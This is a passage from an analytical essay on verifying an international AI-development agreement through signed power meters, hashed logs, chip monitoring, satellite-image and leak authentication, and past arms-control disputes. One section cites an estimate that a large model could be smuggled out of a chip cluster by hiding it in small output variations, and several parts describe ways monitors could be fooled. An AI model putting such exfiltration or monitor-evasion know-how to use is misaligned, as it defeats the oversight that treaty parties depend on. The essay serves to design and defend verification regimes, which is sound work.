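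Governments still have to know which public key belongs to which station. Craft's *A key management concept for the CTBT International Monitoring System* noted that signing requires a trusted way to generate and distribute keys. Crawford and Chadwick's *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system* describes how an unnamed monitoring organisation, which closely resembles the test-ban network, handled this. The organisation relied on a rule that no one person should control any part of the system that others had to trust, rather than chaining together devices from rival states. It issued a certificate, the signed statement that links a public key to a station, only after several operators had requested it. Some underground and undersea instruments were too simple to make a standard request, so observers at the site had to collect the key from the device and vouch for it.

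The organisation's members also preferred a signature standard that could not be used to encrypt messages, because many worried about exporting encryption technology. That standard uses a random number for each signature, so a signature can carry a hidden message. The danger is smaller for a seismic station than for a missile silo, since the treaty lists the stations and members can see the data.

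Signatures cannot show that a sensor was fed a false signal. Sandia says analysts also watch for sudden changes in a station's background noise and check its signals against the rest of the network. A large explosion sends waves to many stations, which arrive at times that depend on each station's distance from it, so anyone who faked the signals at one station would have to explain why the others recorded something else.

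The CTBTO's system of keys and certificates for its monitoring stations needs constant upkeep. In April 2026 the organisation ran a three-day course in Austria on generating the keys and installing the certificates, according to its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*.

### Carrying the design over to AI

No AI agreement yet has such a network, but proposals from 2025 and 2026 describe most of the parts. The simplest thing to measure is electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing the power a data centre draws with what its declared chips should need. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sketches tamper-evident taps that would record random samples of the data entering and leaving each AI chip or server. Tapping individual chips would be very difficult because their connections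 carry terabytes a second. Connections between servers carry about a tenth as much or less and are easier to modify.

Chips could also keep logs of their own work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a separate processor that would authenticate data from an AI chip and count the chip's operations. If someone broke into the device, it would erase its secrets, permanently blowing fuses if necessary.

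*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes the design closest in spirit to Simmons's. A device would sit on the cables between a data centre and the outside world and hash everything that passes. The monitor would receive only the hashes, and the host would keep the data. Passive splitters in the optical fibre would give the host a copy of everything sent to the monitor, so the host could confirm that only hashes were being sent. Neither side would have to trust a processor that the other had built.

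The hashes would be useful because they are commitments. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines a commitment by two properties. It is hiding if it reveals nothing about the message, and binding if nobody can feasibly match it to a second message. A plain hash is binding but may not be hiding, because a recipient could guess a short message and hash the guess to test it. Adding a secret random number to the message before hashing prevents this.

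The monitor could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check whether the host's declared work would have produced that data. It could check a random sample rather than every record. If the host had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the complete device. They estimate that a large model could be smuggled out of a cluster of 200,000 chips in under three days by hiding it in small variations in the cluster's AI outputs, unless engineers remove those variations.

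None of this identifies a training run directly, and neither does a power meter. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a prototype that records training itself. After each update to the model, the software adds a signed entry with fingerprints of the data used and of the model before and after the update. Each entry's starting model must match the previous entry's final model, and the software repeats randomly chosen updates to check whether they give the recorded result. With a model of two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this made training take at most 19% longer.

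The prototype is meant for checking research claims. It assumes that the trainer cannot copy or alter a disguised signing program, which is too optimistic when the trainer is a government that owns the computers. A treaty would need to require that this program run in sealed hardware. It would also need to require logging at all times, since a state planning an illegal training run would otherwise leave the recorder off.

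### Corvia's power log under this scheme

Suppose the treaty body delivered 20 identical meters to Corvia, which picked one at random to install and took the other 19 apart. If the treaty body had rigged one meter, there was a one-in-20 chance that Corvia would install it. Otherwise, Corvia would have taken it apart. Corvia, the treaty body, and a neutral state that both had accepted each supplied a signing device to go beside the meter. The devices generated their keys only after all three parties had sealed the housing.

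The meter takes a reading every second. Once a minute it puts the readings into a record with the time and a sequence number, and the three devices sign it in turn. Corvia's engineers can read each record before it leaves the site.

Every hour the treaty body hashes the last 60 records together with a random number and the previous hour's hash. It sends the result to Corvia, Talland and three other governments, which store it without learning how much power Corvia uses. In 120 days this produces 2,880 hashes, which take up less than 100 kilobytes if each is 32 bytes long.

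When Talland makes its accusation, the treaty body produces 172,800 records that show a draw of about 350 megawatts. Corvia has the originals in its own files. Any government can check the three signatures on each record, recalculate the hourly hashes and compare them with the copies held in five capitals. If somebody had later changed the readings for day 40 from 140 megawatts to 350, the hashes from that day on would no longer match the copies.

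An AI model could still write 120 days of realistic meter readings, but it couldn't sign them. A forger would have had to get Corvia's device to sign false records every minute while the meter was running, when Corvia's engineers could see them. The agreement could also set a deadline for objections, perhaps two days after each record. If Corvia stayed silent for four months and then called the whole log fake, it would have to explain why it hadn't objected earlier.

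### Excuses that signatures leave open

Corvia might say that a thief stole its signing key. The thief would also have needed the keys of the treaty body and the neutral state, all of which were generated inside sealed devices. The lodged hashes limit the damage further, because if Corvia reports the theft on day 121, the governments already hold hashes of every record Talland is relying on. If it reports the theft on day 30, the parties can replace the key and carry on. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a trial in which Sandia engineers replaced the keys at a test-ban radionuclide station remotely, by sending a command to change them and retrieving the new public key.

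A better excuse is that all three devices had the same flaw, which would be plausible if they contained the same chip or ran the same software. Simmons noted that the parties can use different algorithms and key lengths. His chained signatures are only as secure as the mathematics behind them, so using different algorithms gives some protection if somebody breaks one. Lodged hashes also help, because a forger who later breaks a signature scheme cannot change the copies five governments have already stored.

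Corvia could also accept the signatures but say that somebody tampered with the meter to make it read too high. The parties can then check the intrusion switch's record and the seals before opening the meter together and testing it with a known load. Corvia could have put its own meter on the same cable from the start, and an agreement could require this.

An accused state could more convincingly call a chip log fake than a power log. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) estimates that adapting existing seals, locks and cameras to AI chips in data centres would take two to ten person-years, but this would give only minimal protection. Someone could also have corrupted a chip before it arrived. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of chip manufacturing that found no single checking technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Engineers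 can test a power meter fairly thoroughly, but a modern processor has far more places to hide tampering.

Even an untouched meter can receive false input. A guilty host would more likely use this to hide a violation, for instance by running a cable around the meter, but Corvia could claim that saboteurs had fed a false signal into the wiring. Test-ban monitoring compares readings from different stations, but other sites will not register what a data centre does, so monitors would have to compare different kinds of measurement at the same site. A draw of 350 megawatts should also show up in the grid operator's accounts and, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, in the temperature and flow of the cooling water. The sensors should come from different makers and use separate networks, or one intruder could alter them all. If Corvia had been sabotaged, the cooling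 records would support its declared 140 megawatts and help to clear it.

Signatures help least with a log that comes from outside the scheme. Suppose an employee gives Talland a copy of the chip log that Corvia's operators keep for their own use. Corvia will say that genuine monitoring records carry three signatures and this log has none, and widespread signing will have made that argument more persuasive.

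An agreement can prepare for this by requiring Corvia to lodge hourly hashes of its internal logs while keeping the logs themselves at home. If the employee also copied the random numbers, Talland could hash the leaked log and compare the results with what Corvia had lodged months earlier. A match would show that Corvia had committed to that file. A mismatch would prove much less, because the employee might have edited the log or Corvia might have lodged hashes of a false one. If Corvia trained at an undeclared site, there would be no meter, signatures or lodged hashes, and Talland would have to rely on satellite images and leaks.

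## Authenticating satellite images and leaked documents

An accuser collects satellite images and leaks without the host's cooperation, so neither carries the host's signature. Talland therefore has to authenticate its photograph and the engineer's message by comparing them with records that a forger could not have controlled.

### Checking a satellite image

The treaty body should first get the original data from the satellite operator rather than rely on Talland's copy. According to SpaceNews' *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?*, established operators deliver each image with metadata identifying the sensor, capture time, precise location and chain of custody (the record of everyone who held the image and what they did to it). The original also contains more than the published picture. Many satellites record several bands of light, including infrared, and a forger would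 have to invent all of them consistently.

Comparing an image with the original also exposes cosmetic changes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of American strikes on Iran, the Chinese company MizarVision posted a colour image of a ship burning at an Iranian naval base. The American operator Vantor recognised it as a picture from one of its own satellites, which records only in black and white, so somebody had used AI to add the colour. Such a change lets the accused state point to a real alteration, even if the event in the picture happened. As a Vantor director told SpaceNews, an intact chain of custody rules out tampering by outsiders. It does not rule out tampering by the company's own staff, which matters if the company depends on Talland's government for business.

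The next check compares the claimed time with the satellite's orbit. Public catalogues list the orbits of commercial satellites, so anyone can calculate where one was at a given moment. If Talland's image is labelled 10:42 and the satellite was over another continent at that time, the label is false. The viewing angle must also match the satellite's position. From a satellite 500 kilometres up and 300 kilometres to the west, the roof of a 15-metre hall would appear about ten metres east of its base. However, a forger can consult the same catalogue and choose a time when the satellite passed over the site.

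Shadows provide another way to check when an image was taken. On level ground, a shadow's length is the building's height divided by the tangent of the sun's elevation. A 15-metre hall casts an 18-metre shadow when the sun is 40 degrees above the horizon, but only a 10.5-metre one at 55 degrees. Analysts can compare the hall's shadow with that of the declared hall next door, since both must point the same way and imply the same solar elevation. They can also compare clouds, snow and wet ground with weather records.

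A careful forger could pass these tests too. *Deepfake Geospatial Information* (Glaser, 2023) describes a project in which researchers laid out a fictitious nuclear plant in a video-game engine and used an AI model to make the result look like a satellite photograph. The engine let them choose the time of day, cloud cover and viewing angle.

Earlier images of the site are much harder to dismiss as fake. A large hall takes months to build, so cleared ground, foundations and steelwork should appear in pictures that several organisations took before anyone accused Corvia. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten metres per pixel, which is too coarse to show a cooling unit but fine enough to show a 200-metre hall being built.

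Investigators have exposed several fakes this way. After an attack on the airport in Niamey, Niger, on 29 January 2026, news reports carried a picture with AI-generated smoke and fire. Vantor had photographed the airport the same day and found that the picture showed a different airport. The Tehran Times published an image of what it said was a destroyed American radar base in Qatar. The image was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain.

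Older images can also confirm pictures from a distrusted source. During the war, Iranian state-affiliated media published satellite images of damage to American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that the Washington Post located 128 of them and checked 109 against Sentinel-2 images. *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) adds that the reporters also overlaid the Iranian images on the latest high-resolution American ones they could get. The comparisons suggested that the Iranian images were genuine. The Post counted 228 damaged or destroyed structures and pieces of equipment at 15 sites, including ten structures that the Iranian images had not shown.

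The last check is to get a new image from an operator in another country. If the hall was invented, the image will show an empty field. A radar satellite can take the image through cloud or at night. The treaty body also has to check whether the operator depends on companies or governments in other countries. Kelevitch points out that the United Arab Emirates controls its own radar satellites but built them with a Finnish company, which is subject to European export controls. If Corvia demolishes or disguises the hall before the new image is taken, the treaty body would have to rely on the older images to show that it had been there.

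### What content credentials prove

Operators could make the first of these checks easier by signing their images. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group led by Adobe. Provenance is an item's documented history from capture to presentation. Under the standard, a camera, program or company attaches a digitally signed "content credential" to a file. The credential contains a hash of the image and statements about when and how it was made and edited.

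A valid credential proves that whoever held the signing key vouched for the statements in it and that the file has not changed since, but not that the statements are true. A company could sign a synthetic image, and a camera will sign a photograph of a screen. Faulty equipment can also sign misleading images. In 2025 a photographer found that a Nikon camera's multiple-exposure mode would put a valid credential on a picture the camera had not taken, and Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued.

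A missing credential proves even less, because many genuine images never had one. Social media platforms also re-encode uploaded files, which can change their metadata, as anlen and Wojciak note in *TRIED*, a study from the human rights organisation WITNESS. Glaser argues that it is better to mark authentic media than fakes, because forgers will not label their own work.

It is best to sign satellite images digitally on the satellite or at the ground station that receives the data. Each later step, such as sharpening or cropping, creates a new file, whose credential can list these steps and refer to the original. Talland could then publish a version with arrows and captions that anyone could trace to the data the operator received. Corvia could still say that the operator had lied, so the treaty body would also need images from other operators.

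### The imagery restrictions of 2026

Independent checking requires access to other people's images, and the Iran war showed how quickly governments can restrict it. Planet Labs, an American company with more than 200 satellites, can photograph most of the world's land every day. CJR reports that on 6 March 2026 the company began delaying the release of new images of the Gulf region by four days. Within a week it had extended the delay to two weeks and the area to all of Iran. By then Vantor, another imagery provider, was also delaying or blocking images, according to Al-Monitor (2026). On 4 April Planet Labs began withholding images indefinitely. Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that the American government had asked all imagery providers to do so. Vantor said it was following its own policies.

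Planet Labs reopened its archive in early July, after nearly four months, according to SatNews (2026). But Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026), which summarises a New York Times opinion piece, describes access in November as only partly restored and says the restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon.

European images were only a partial substitute. According to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026), an AFP report, the European Union announced in July that it would delay images of the Gulf of Oman at American request, then withdrew the decision two weeks later. In late October the investigative group Bellingcat revealed that since March the EU's open platform had been publishing images of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank more than 24 hours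 late. The European Commission then acknowledged "restrictive measures" but did not confirm which areas they covered.

American officials feared that Iran would use commercial images to find targets. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any American company's images, and Iran had other sources. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay would solve the targeting problem but that he was not sure an indefinite hold would. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the U.S. Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the same places.

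Meanwhile, the New York Times identified more than 110 AI-generated images and videos about the war in its first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that the blackout removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people were still arguing about what had happened. The restrictions also affected arms control. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) lists the monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work they hindered.

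A short delay in releasing images would do less harm to an accusation about a training run, because the data centre stays in place and the run may last months, but an indefinite delay would be serious. If Talland's government asked its companies to withhold images of Corvia, neutral states would have only the images Talland chose to show them, and Corvia could reasonably ask what the others showed. Planet Labs kept photographing the Middle East and storing the images throughout its blackout, so researchers could later fill in the missing months. An AI agreement could similarly require members to let their satellite companies keep photographing data centres, and also to let them send the images to the treaty body without delay.

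### What people and detectors can tell by looking

When nobody can get the original data or a second image, people fall back on inspecting the picture or running it through software. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) measured how well both work. The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in civil disputes, such as dented cars and spoiled food, and had six image generators each make a synthetic version of every photograph. They showed 136 people without forensic training 20 images each, and showed four general-purpose AI models all 1,400.

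Participants were right 64.8 per cent of the time. They caught 93 per cent of the fakes from the weakest generator, but only 48.5 and 51 per cent of those from the best two, which is no better than guessing. They also rejected 35.8 per cent of the real photographs. They did worst on receipts and lists, calling 51.3 per cent of the genuine ones fake, often because of creases or crooked text. People judging scanned documents by eye could make the same mistake.

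The AI models made the opposite mistake. They never classified a real photograph as synthetic, but on average they caught only 44.1 per cent of the fakes, and 5.9 per cent of those from the hardest generator. If one of these models classifies a picture as real, that is therefore almost no evidence that a forger with good tools didn't make it. Using several models helps little, because they tend to miss the same images. All four missed the same 38.8 per cent of the fakes, whereas they would all have missed only about 10 per cent if their errors had been independent. Three specialised detectors did even worse, and one caught none of the 1,200 fakes.

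Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, tested satellite images, which Tan and colleagues did not. Their group at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained five detectors on real and synthetic overhead images. Four were right 94 to 99 per cent of the time on new images from the same satellites and generators. Their accuracy fell to between 69 and 82 per cent on images from unfamiliar sources and generators, and the fifth detector did poorly on both sets.

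This drop explains why a detector's score cannot settle a dispute. One of the detectors, Co-Spy, flagged all the fakes from familiar generators and 10 per cent of the real images from familiar sources, so it was 10 times as likely to flag a fake as a real image. With unfamiliar material it flagged 83 per cent of the fakes and 46 per cent of the real images, which made it only 1.8 times as likely to flag a fake. A judge who initially thought forgery and authenticity equally likely could be 91 per cent confident that a flagged image was forged in the first case, but only 64 per cent confident in the second. Nobody can say which figure applies to Talland's photograph without knowing how closely it resembles the training images. If the photograph is a forgery, that resemblance depends on which generator made it, and nobody has identified the generator.

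Small edits to a real photograph are a separate problem. Arndt and colleagues tested TruFor, a program that marks altered pixels, on a scale where 1 means it marked exactly the right ones. TruFor scored 0.95 on the kind of edits it had trained on and 0.27 on a new collection. Training on that collection raised the second score to 0.80. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture were among the hardest edits to find. Someone could frame Corvia this way by copying the declared hall and pasting it next door.

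A detector's failure to find manipulation does not prove that a file is authentic. Anlen and Wojciak describe a genuine video of a vice-presidential candidate in Ghana, which the candidate dismissed as a deepfake. Forensic experts confirmed that it was authentic but struggled to demonstrate this, because proving that nobody manipulated a file is harder than finding a manipulation. Detectors also perform worst on compressed, low-quality copies, which are often all that the public has. If a detector flags a file as manipulated, that is a good reason to request the original data, but it should not decide the case.

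### Iran's nuclear documents and the Niger letters

A forger has more freedom with a leaked document than with a satellite image, which must be consistent with the satellite's orbit and with archived photographs. To authenticate a document, investigators compare its details with information from other sources. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes for the United Nations, did this in two cases and reached opposite conclusions.

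In February 2003, American officials gave the International Atomic Energy Agency copies of letters in which Niger appeared to agree to sell Iraq 500 tonnes of uranium. A letter dated October 2000 bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. Another, supposedly from Niger's president, cited the constitution of 1965, although the country had adopted a new one in 1999. The agency also compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. A 2004 British review led by Lord Butler still considered the claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa well founded, based on other intelligence.

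The Iranian case has lasted more than twenty years. In 2004 American intelligence obtained over a thousand pages of electronic documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran. American officials showed material from them to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2005. The documents described work on a uranium compound called green salt, on high explosives and their detonators, and on fitting what looked like a nuclear warhead to a missile. The IAEA called these projects the "alleged studies". Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that they lacked official seals and secrecy markings.

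Iran nevertheless confirmed some of the documents' contents. In 2008 it acknowledged tests that fired two or three detonators within about a microsecond of one another, but said the tests were for civil and conventional military purposes. Part of the dispute then shifted from whether the documents were authentic to what they showed.

In a November 2011 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency explained why it found the information on Iran's suspected nuclear weapons work credible overall. The documents were technically complex, were consistent with one another and included routine working correspondence. More than ten governments had supplied related material, including records of purchases, payments and foreign travel. The agency had also interviewed people involved in the activities, including a leading member of the smuggling network that had supplied Iran, and their accounts matched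 in timing and technical detail. Outsiders could not tell how many of the governments had drawn on the same original source. In 2015 the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, but that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some technical skills.

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages and a similar number of computer files. Iranian officials dismissed this archive as a fabrication too, but the agency could now look for physical traces. In 2019 and 2020 its inspectors took samples at three undeclared sites, some of which the archive had reportedly helped to identify, and found particles of processed uranium at all three. In May 2025 the agency concluded that two of these sites, and another that Iran had razed years earlier,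 had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s.

Forgery cannot explain uranium in the ground. Iran suggested that saboteurs might have put it there, and in June 2025 it was still accusing the International Atomic Energy Agency of relying on forged documents from Israel.

Some outsiders have doubted the documents as well. ElBaradei, who led the agency until 2009, wrote in his memoirs that questions about their authenticity remained open. Robert Kelley, a former IAEA inspector, criticised the 2011 report for relying on old and thinly sourced material. The journalist Gareth Porter argues in his book *Manufactured Crisis* (2014) that the papers were forged. He points out that the missile drawings show a nose cone that Iran was already replacing. He adds that a letter from an engineering firm has handwritten notes linking it to the missile project, but Iran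 produced a copy without them.

Neither point is conclusive. Engineers might have started from the older missile, and somebody in Iran could have written notes on one copy of the letter and not on another. Sceptics gained a better argument in 2015, when an American trial publicised a CIA operation that had passed flawed nuclear blueprints to Iran in 2000. The operation gave them a reason to examine anything from an intelligence service. The interviews, Iran's admissions and the uranium particles now make it very unlikely that somebody invented the whole collection, but they don't prove that every page is genuine.

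The agency used similar checks in both cases. It compared names, dates and formats with other records and looked for facts that the supplier of the documents did not control. One clear contradiction was enough to discredit a Niger letter, while confidence in the Iranian papers grew slowly as independent details agreed. The agency had also rejected forged evidence from Washington in 2003, which made it harder to claim that it accepted whatever it received. Language models have since made the easiest of these checks less useful, because a forger can ask a model for the name of Niger's foreign minister in 2000. Investigators therefore need details that were not public when the document appeared.

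### Proving a leak without exposing its source

The details that authenticate a leak can also identify the person who leaked it. The IAEA faced this problem with the Iranian material. It reported in 2008 that it had received much of the material only in electronic form and did not have permission to give Iran copies. Iran could then ask, with some justification, how it was supposed to answer documents it could not examine.

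Sharing or publishing a leaked document can expose its source. In 2017 the American news site The Intercept received a secret NSA report and gave a copy to the government to check that it was genuine. Officials saw creases suggesting that somebody had printed it, and their records showed that six people had done so. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison. A state can also give each official a slightly different version of a document, so that a single published sentence identifies the leaker.

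An accuser can limit the risk by letting a few trusted experts see everything while the public sees little. In January 2019 Israel allowed a group from Harvard's Belfer Center to examine part of the Tehran archive. Outsiders are reassured by such visits only if they trust the experts, and Israel controlled what the visitors saw. An accuser could make the visits more convincing by letting the accused state or a neutral one nominate some of the experts, and by letting the experts choose pages at random.

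The accuser can reach more people by publishing some passages of a leaked document and removing names, dates and anything else that only a few people knew. The accused state can then say that the missing parts change the meaning. The accuser can reduce this problem by giving the full text to the treaty body's experts, who can confirm that the published passages are accurate and not misleading.

Digital signatures can sometimes authenticate leaked emails. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, which is meant to stop people from faking a sender's address. Anyone who has the complete message and the server's public key can check the signature years later, without trusting the leaker. In 2022 two experts working for the Washington Post used such signatures to verify thousands of emails from a copy of a laptop drive belonging to Hunter Biden, the president's son,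 though they could not verify most of the drive's contents.

A valid signature on an email shows that it passed through the organisation's server and that the signed parts have not changed. It does not show who wrote the email, since a hacker could have used the account. The signature normally covers the whole text, so removing even one name makes ordinary checking impossible. Cryptographers have built tools that prove a signed email contains certain words while hiding the rest, but few governments would know how to assess such a proof. The accused state could also publish its old secret keys, which would let anyone forge its past emails. An accuser can guard against this by lodging a hash of the email as soon as it arrives.

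### Talland's photograph and message

Talland's photograph should be fairly easy to authenticate. The treaty body buys the original data directly from the satellite company and confirms that the satellite was in the right place and that the shadows of both halls fit the stated time. It then searches Sentinel-2's archive and finds bare ground 14 months earlier, foundations three months after that, and a finished roof by the following winter. Finally, it orders a radar image from a company in a country not allied with Talland, and that image also shows the hall. To call the photograph fake, Corvia would have to claim that several unconnected organisations had falsified their records, some of them more than a year before the accusation. Corvia would do better to accept that the hall exists and argue about its purpose.

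The message is harder to authenticate because it came from an internal chat system, so it has no email signature, and the unknown sender removed the names and the exact time. Anyone who had seen the photograph could have invented the message's main claim, so the treaty body's experts should study the minor details. Suppose the engineer complains that a cooling failure shut down the second hall for six hours on a particular day, and the treaty body's unpublished meter readings show the site's power draw falling by 210 megawatts for the same six hours. A forger could have known this only by getting into the meter data or having a source inside the site.

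Talland might want to publish the complaint about the cooling failure because it is convincing, but perhaps only four people were on duty that night, and Corvia's security service would investigate them first. Talland can show the sentence to the treaty body's experts and leave it out of the public version. The experts could then report that the message contains accurate information that was not public when Talland received it. They should state separately how confident they are that the engineer was right about the training run, because an authentic message can still be mistaken.

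## Deciding what to publish, when and through whom

Talland can now defend all three pieces of evidence, but it still has to decide how to use them. It can confront Corvia privately or publicly, release the evidence or only its conclusions, act now or finish its analysis first, and speak alone or through others.

A private approach lets a guilty state stop without public humiliation and lets an innocent one clear up a mistake. It also gives a guilty state time to move equipment, hunt for the leaker and prepare a denial. A public accusation brings pressure from other governments, but leaders who have denied something publicly find it harder to back down.

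Outsiders can check an accusation if the accuser publishes the original evidence, but doing so may reveal what its satellites can see or who talked to its embassy. Publishing only the conclusions protects those secrets, but outsiders then have to trust the accuser.

Timing matters particularly for a training run. Under the figures assumed for Corvia, a run using both halls would pass the limit on about day 93. If Talland accused Corvia on day 60, it might prevent the breach, but it could prove only that Corvia had concealed a hall. If it waited until day 120, it could prove more, but Corvia would already have its model.

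The accuser usually understands the evidence best, but everyone knows it has an interest in the outcome. An ally, a treaty body or an independent analyst may persuade people who distrust the accuser, but may also take longer or reach a more cautious conclusion than the accuser wanted.

### The 9M729 missile and the cost of secrecy

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2008 the United States saw Russia begin testing a new cruise missile, but an accusation then would have been a guess, because the missile would have been legal if Russia had meant it for ships or aircraft. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that information showing it was ground-launched emerged only in 2011, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *One Year Later* (2016).

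American officials raised a suspected treaty violation with Russia in May 2013 and briefed NATO allies the following January, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). In July 2014 the State Department publicly declared that Russia had violated the treaty, but it neither named the missile nor described the evidence. Russia denied any violation and complained that the Americans had given no details.

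By 2017 the Americans had privately given Russia details including its own designation for the launcher's chassis, the names of the companies involved and the coordinates of the tests. Gottemoeller had said in 2015 that Russian officials already had more than enough to find the programme in their own records. Because the public had not seen the details, Russia could keep demanding proof. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reports that Moscow often argued that it must be complying because Washington had published no proof. That does not follow, because an accuser protecting a good source may publish as little as one with no source.

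In November 2017 a White House official, Christopher Ford, publicly identified the missile as the 9M729, according to CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russia, which had until then denied that the missile existed, now acknowledged it but said it could not reach the banned ranges. On 26 November 2018 Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, called the American claims "fabrications" and said the missile had flown less than 480 kilometres in a maximum-range test the previous year.

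Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, gave the first detailed public account four days later. ODNI's *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains that Russia carried out two kinds of test. It flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles intended for ships or aircraft, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile ground-launched missile with a banned range. Ryabkov's figure could therefore have been accurate for the test he described without disproving the accusation.

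Even after Coats's account, the public had to trust American intelligence on the main point, that both kinds of test had used the same missile. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) suggests that proving this would have required methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data a missile transmits in flight, and that the need to protect such methods probably explains the earlier silence. Coats supported part of this explanation when he said Russia had demanded more information to learn how the Americans had detected the violation.

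The Obama administration wanted to bring Russia back into compliance, and may also have kept quiet because it thought this would be easier without a public argument over each piece of evidence. Some senators suspected that officials had stayed silent to avoid endangering the New START nuclear treaty, which the Senate debated in 2010. Gottemoeller replied that officials did not know at the time that the missile was ground-launched.

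The need to protect sources justified withholding telemetry, but it was a weaker reason to withhold what the United States had already told Russia. Russia already had the chassis designation and the test coordinates, so publishing them would have revealed little more to it. Publication might have revealed something about American intelligence to other rivals, but it would also have made it harder for Russia to claim that it had received no details. Naming the missile was enough to make Russia abandon its first denial.

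### Douma and the cost of delay

On 7 April 2018, gas cylinders hit two residential buildings in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. CSIS estimates that between 40 and 70 people died. Russian and Syrian officials and state media denied that a chemical attack had happened and circulated several conflicting explanations. Networks of fake accounts in Syria, Russia and Iran spread accusations against the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue organisation, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors had to investigate the attack.

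The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites on 14 April, before the inspectors had seen the buildings. The inspectors reached Damascus that day but did not enter Douma until 21 April. Syria and Russia said the area was unsafe, and gunmen did fire on a United Nations security team that visited ahead of the inspectors on 18 April. Western governments accused the two countries of obstruction. By the time the inspectors entered, two weeks had passed since the attack, and somebody could have altered the scene.

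In an interim report in July, the inspectors said they had found no trace of nerve agents, although early accounts had mentioned sarin. In their final report, on 1 March 2019, they found reasonable grounds to believe that somebody had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon, but they had no mandate to say who had used it.

Open-source investigators, who work from public material, published much sooner. Bellingcat used photographs and videos from social media to locate the buildings and work out the timing. It tentatively concluded that a helicopter from the Syrian air base at Dumayr had dropped a cylinder of chlorine. The New York Times published a visual reconstruction in June 2018. Neither investigation could replace an inspection, because both lacked samples and depended on footage from people whom Russia accused of staging the scene. But readers could follow their reasoning,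 and governments could cite them without revealing intelligence.

The OPCW then had to deal with leaks from its own staff. In May 2019 a group of academics published an engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. CSIS says the dispute reached a wide audience that October, when WikiLeaks published material from two dissenting inspectors. The second inspector complained that managers had removed important doubts from a draft of the interim report. He argued that the inspectors had found only small amounts of chlorine compounds and that toxicologists had said the victims' symptoms did not fit chlorine. Critics concluded that the organisation had suppressed evidence of a staged attack.

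An OPCW inquiry replied in February 2020 that both men had breached confidentiality and overstated their roles. Henderson had played a minor supporting role, and the other inspector had left before the team did most of its analysis. Their limited involvement was a reason to give their conclusions less weight, but a breach of confidentiality does not make an engineering argument wrong. The organisation also pointed out that independent engineers had studied the damage for the final report.

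In January 2023, a separate OPCW team with the power to assign responsibility gave a fuller technical answer. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had taken off from Dumayr and dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people the team identified. The team used 70 samples, 66 witness statements, and computer models of the cylinders' fall and the spread of the gas. It also investigated the alternative explanations suggested by Syria and other governments, but found no concrete information to support them. Russia and Syria rejected the finding. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical workers from Douma told the news agency AFP that officials had pressed them to deny the attack.

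The OPCW could have made the leaks less damaging by stating Henderson's view of the cylinders in the final report and explaining why the team disagreed. Readers would have seen his argument alongside the reply, and nobody could have presented it later as a hidden truth. An inspectorate should in any case expect its drafts to become public. Kerr notes that Russian military intelligence tried to hack the OPCW in 2018.

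The Douma inspectors could have released more findings in stages, with a list of the questions still open. But the case does not show that they should have published everything in the first week. If they had confirmed the early reports of sarin, they would have had to retract that finding.

### Choosing a messenger

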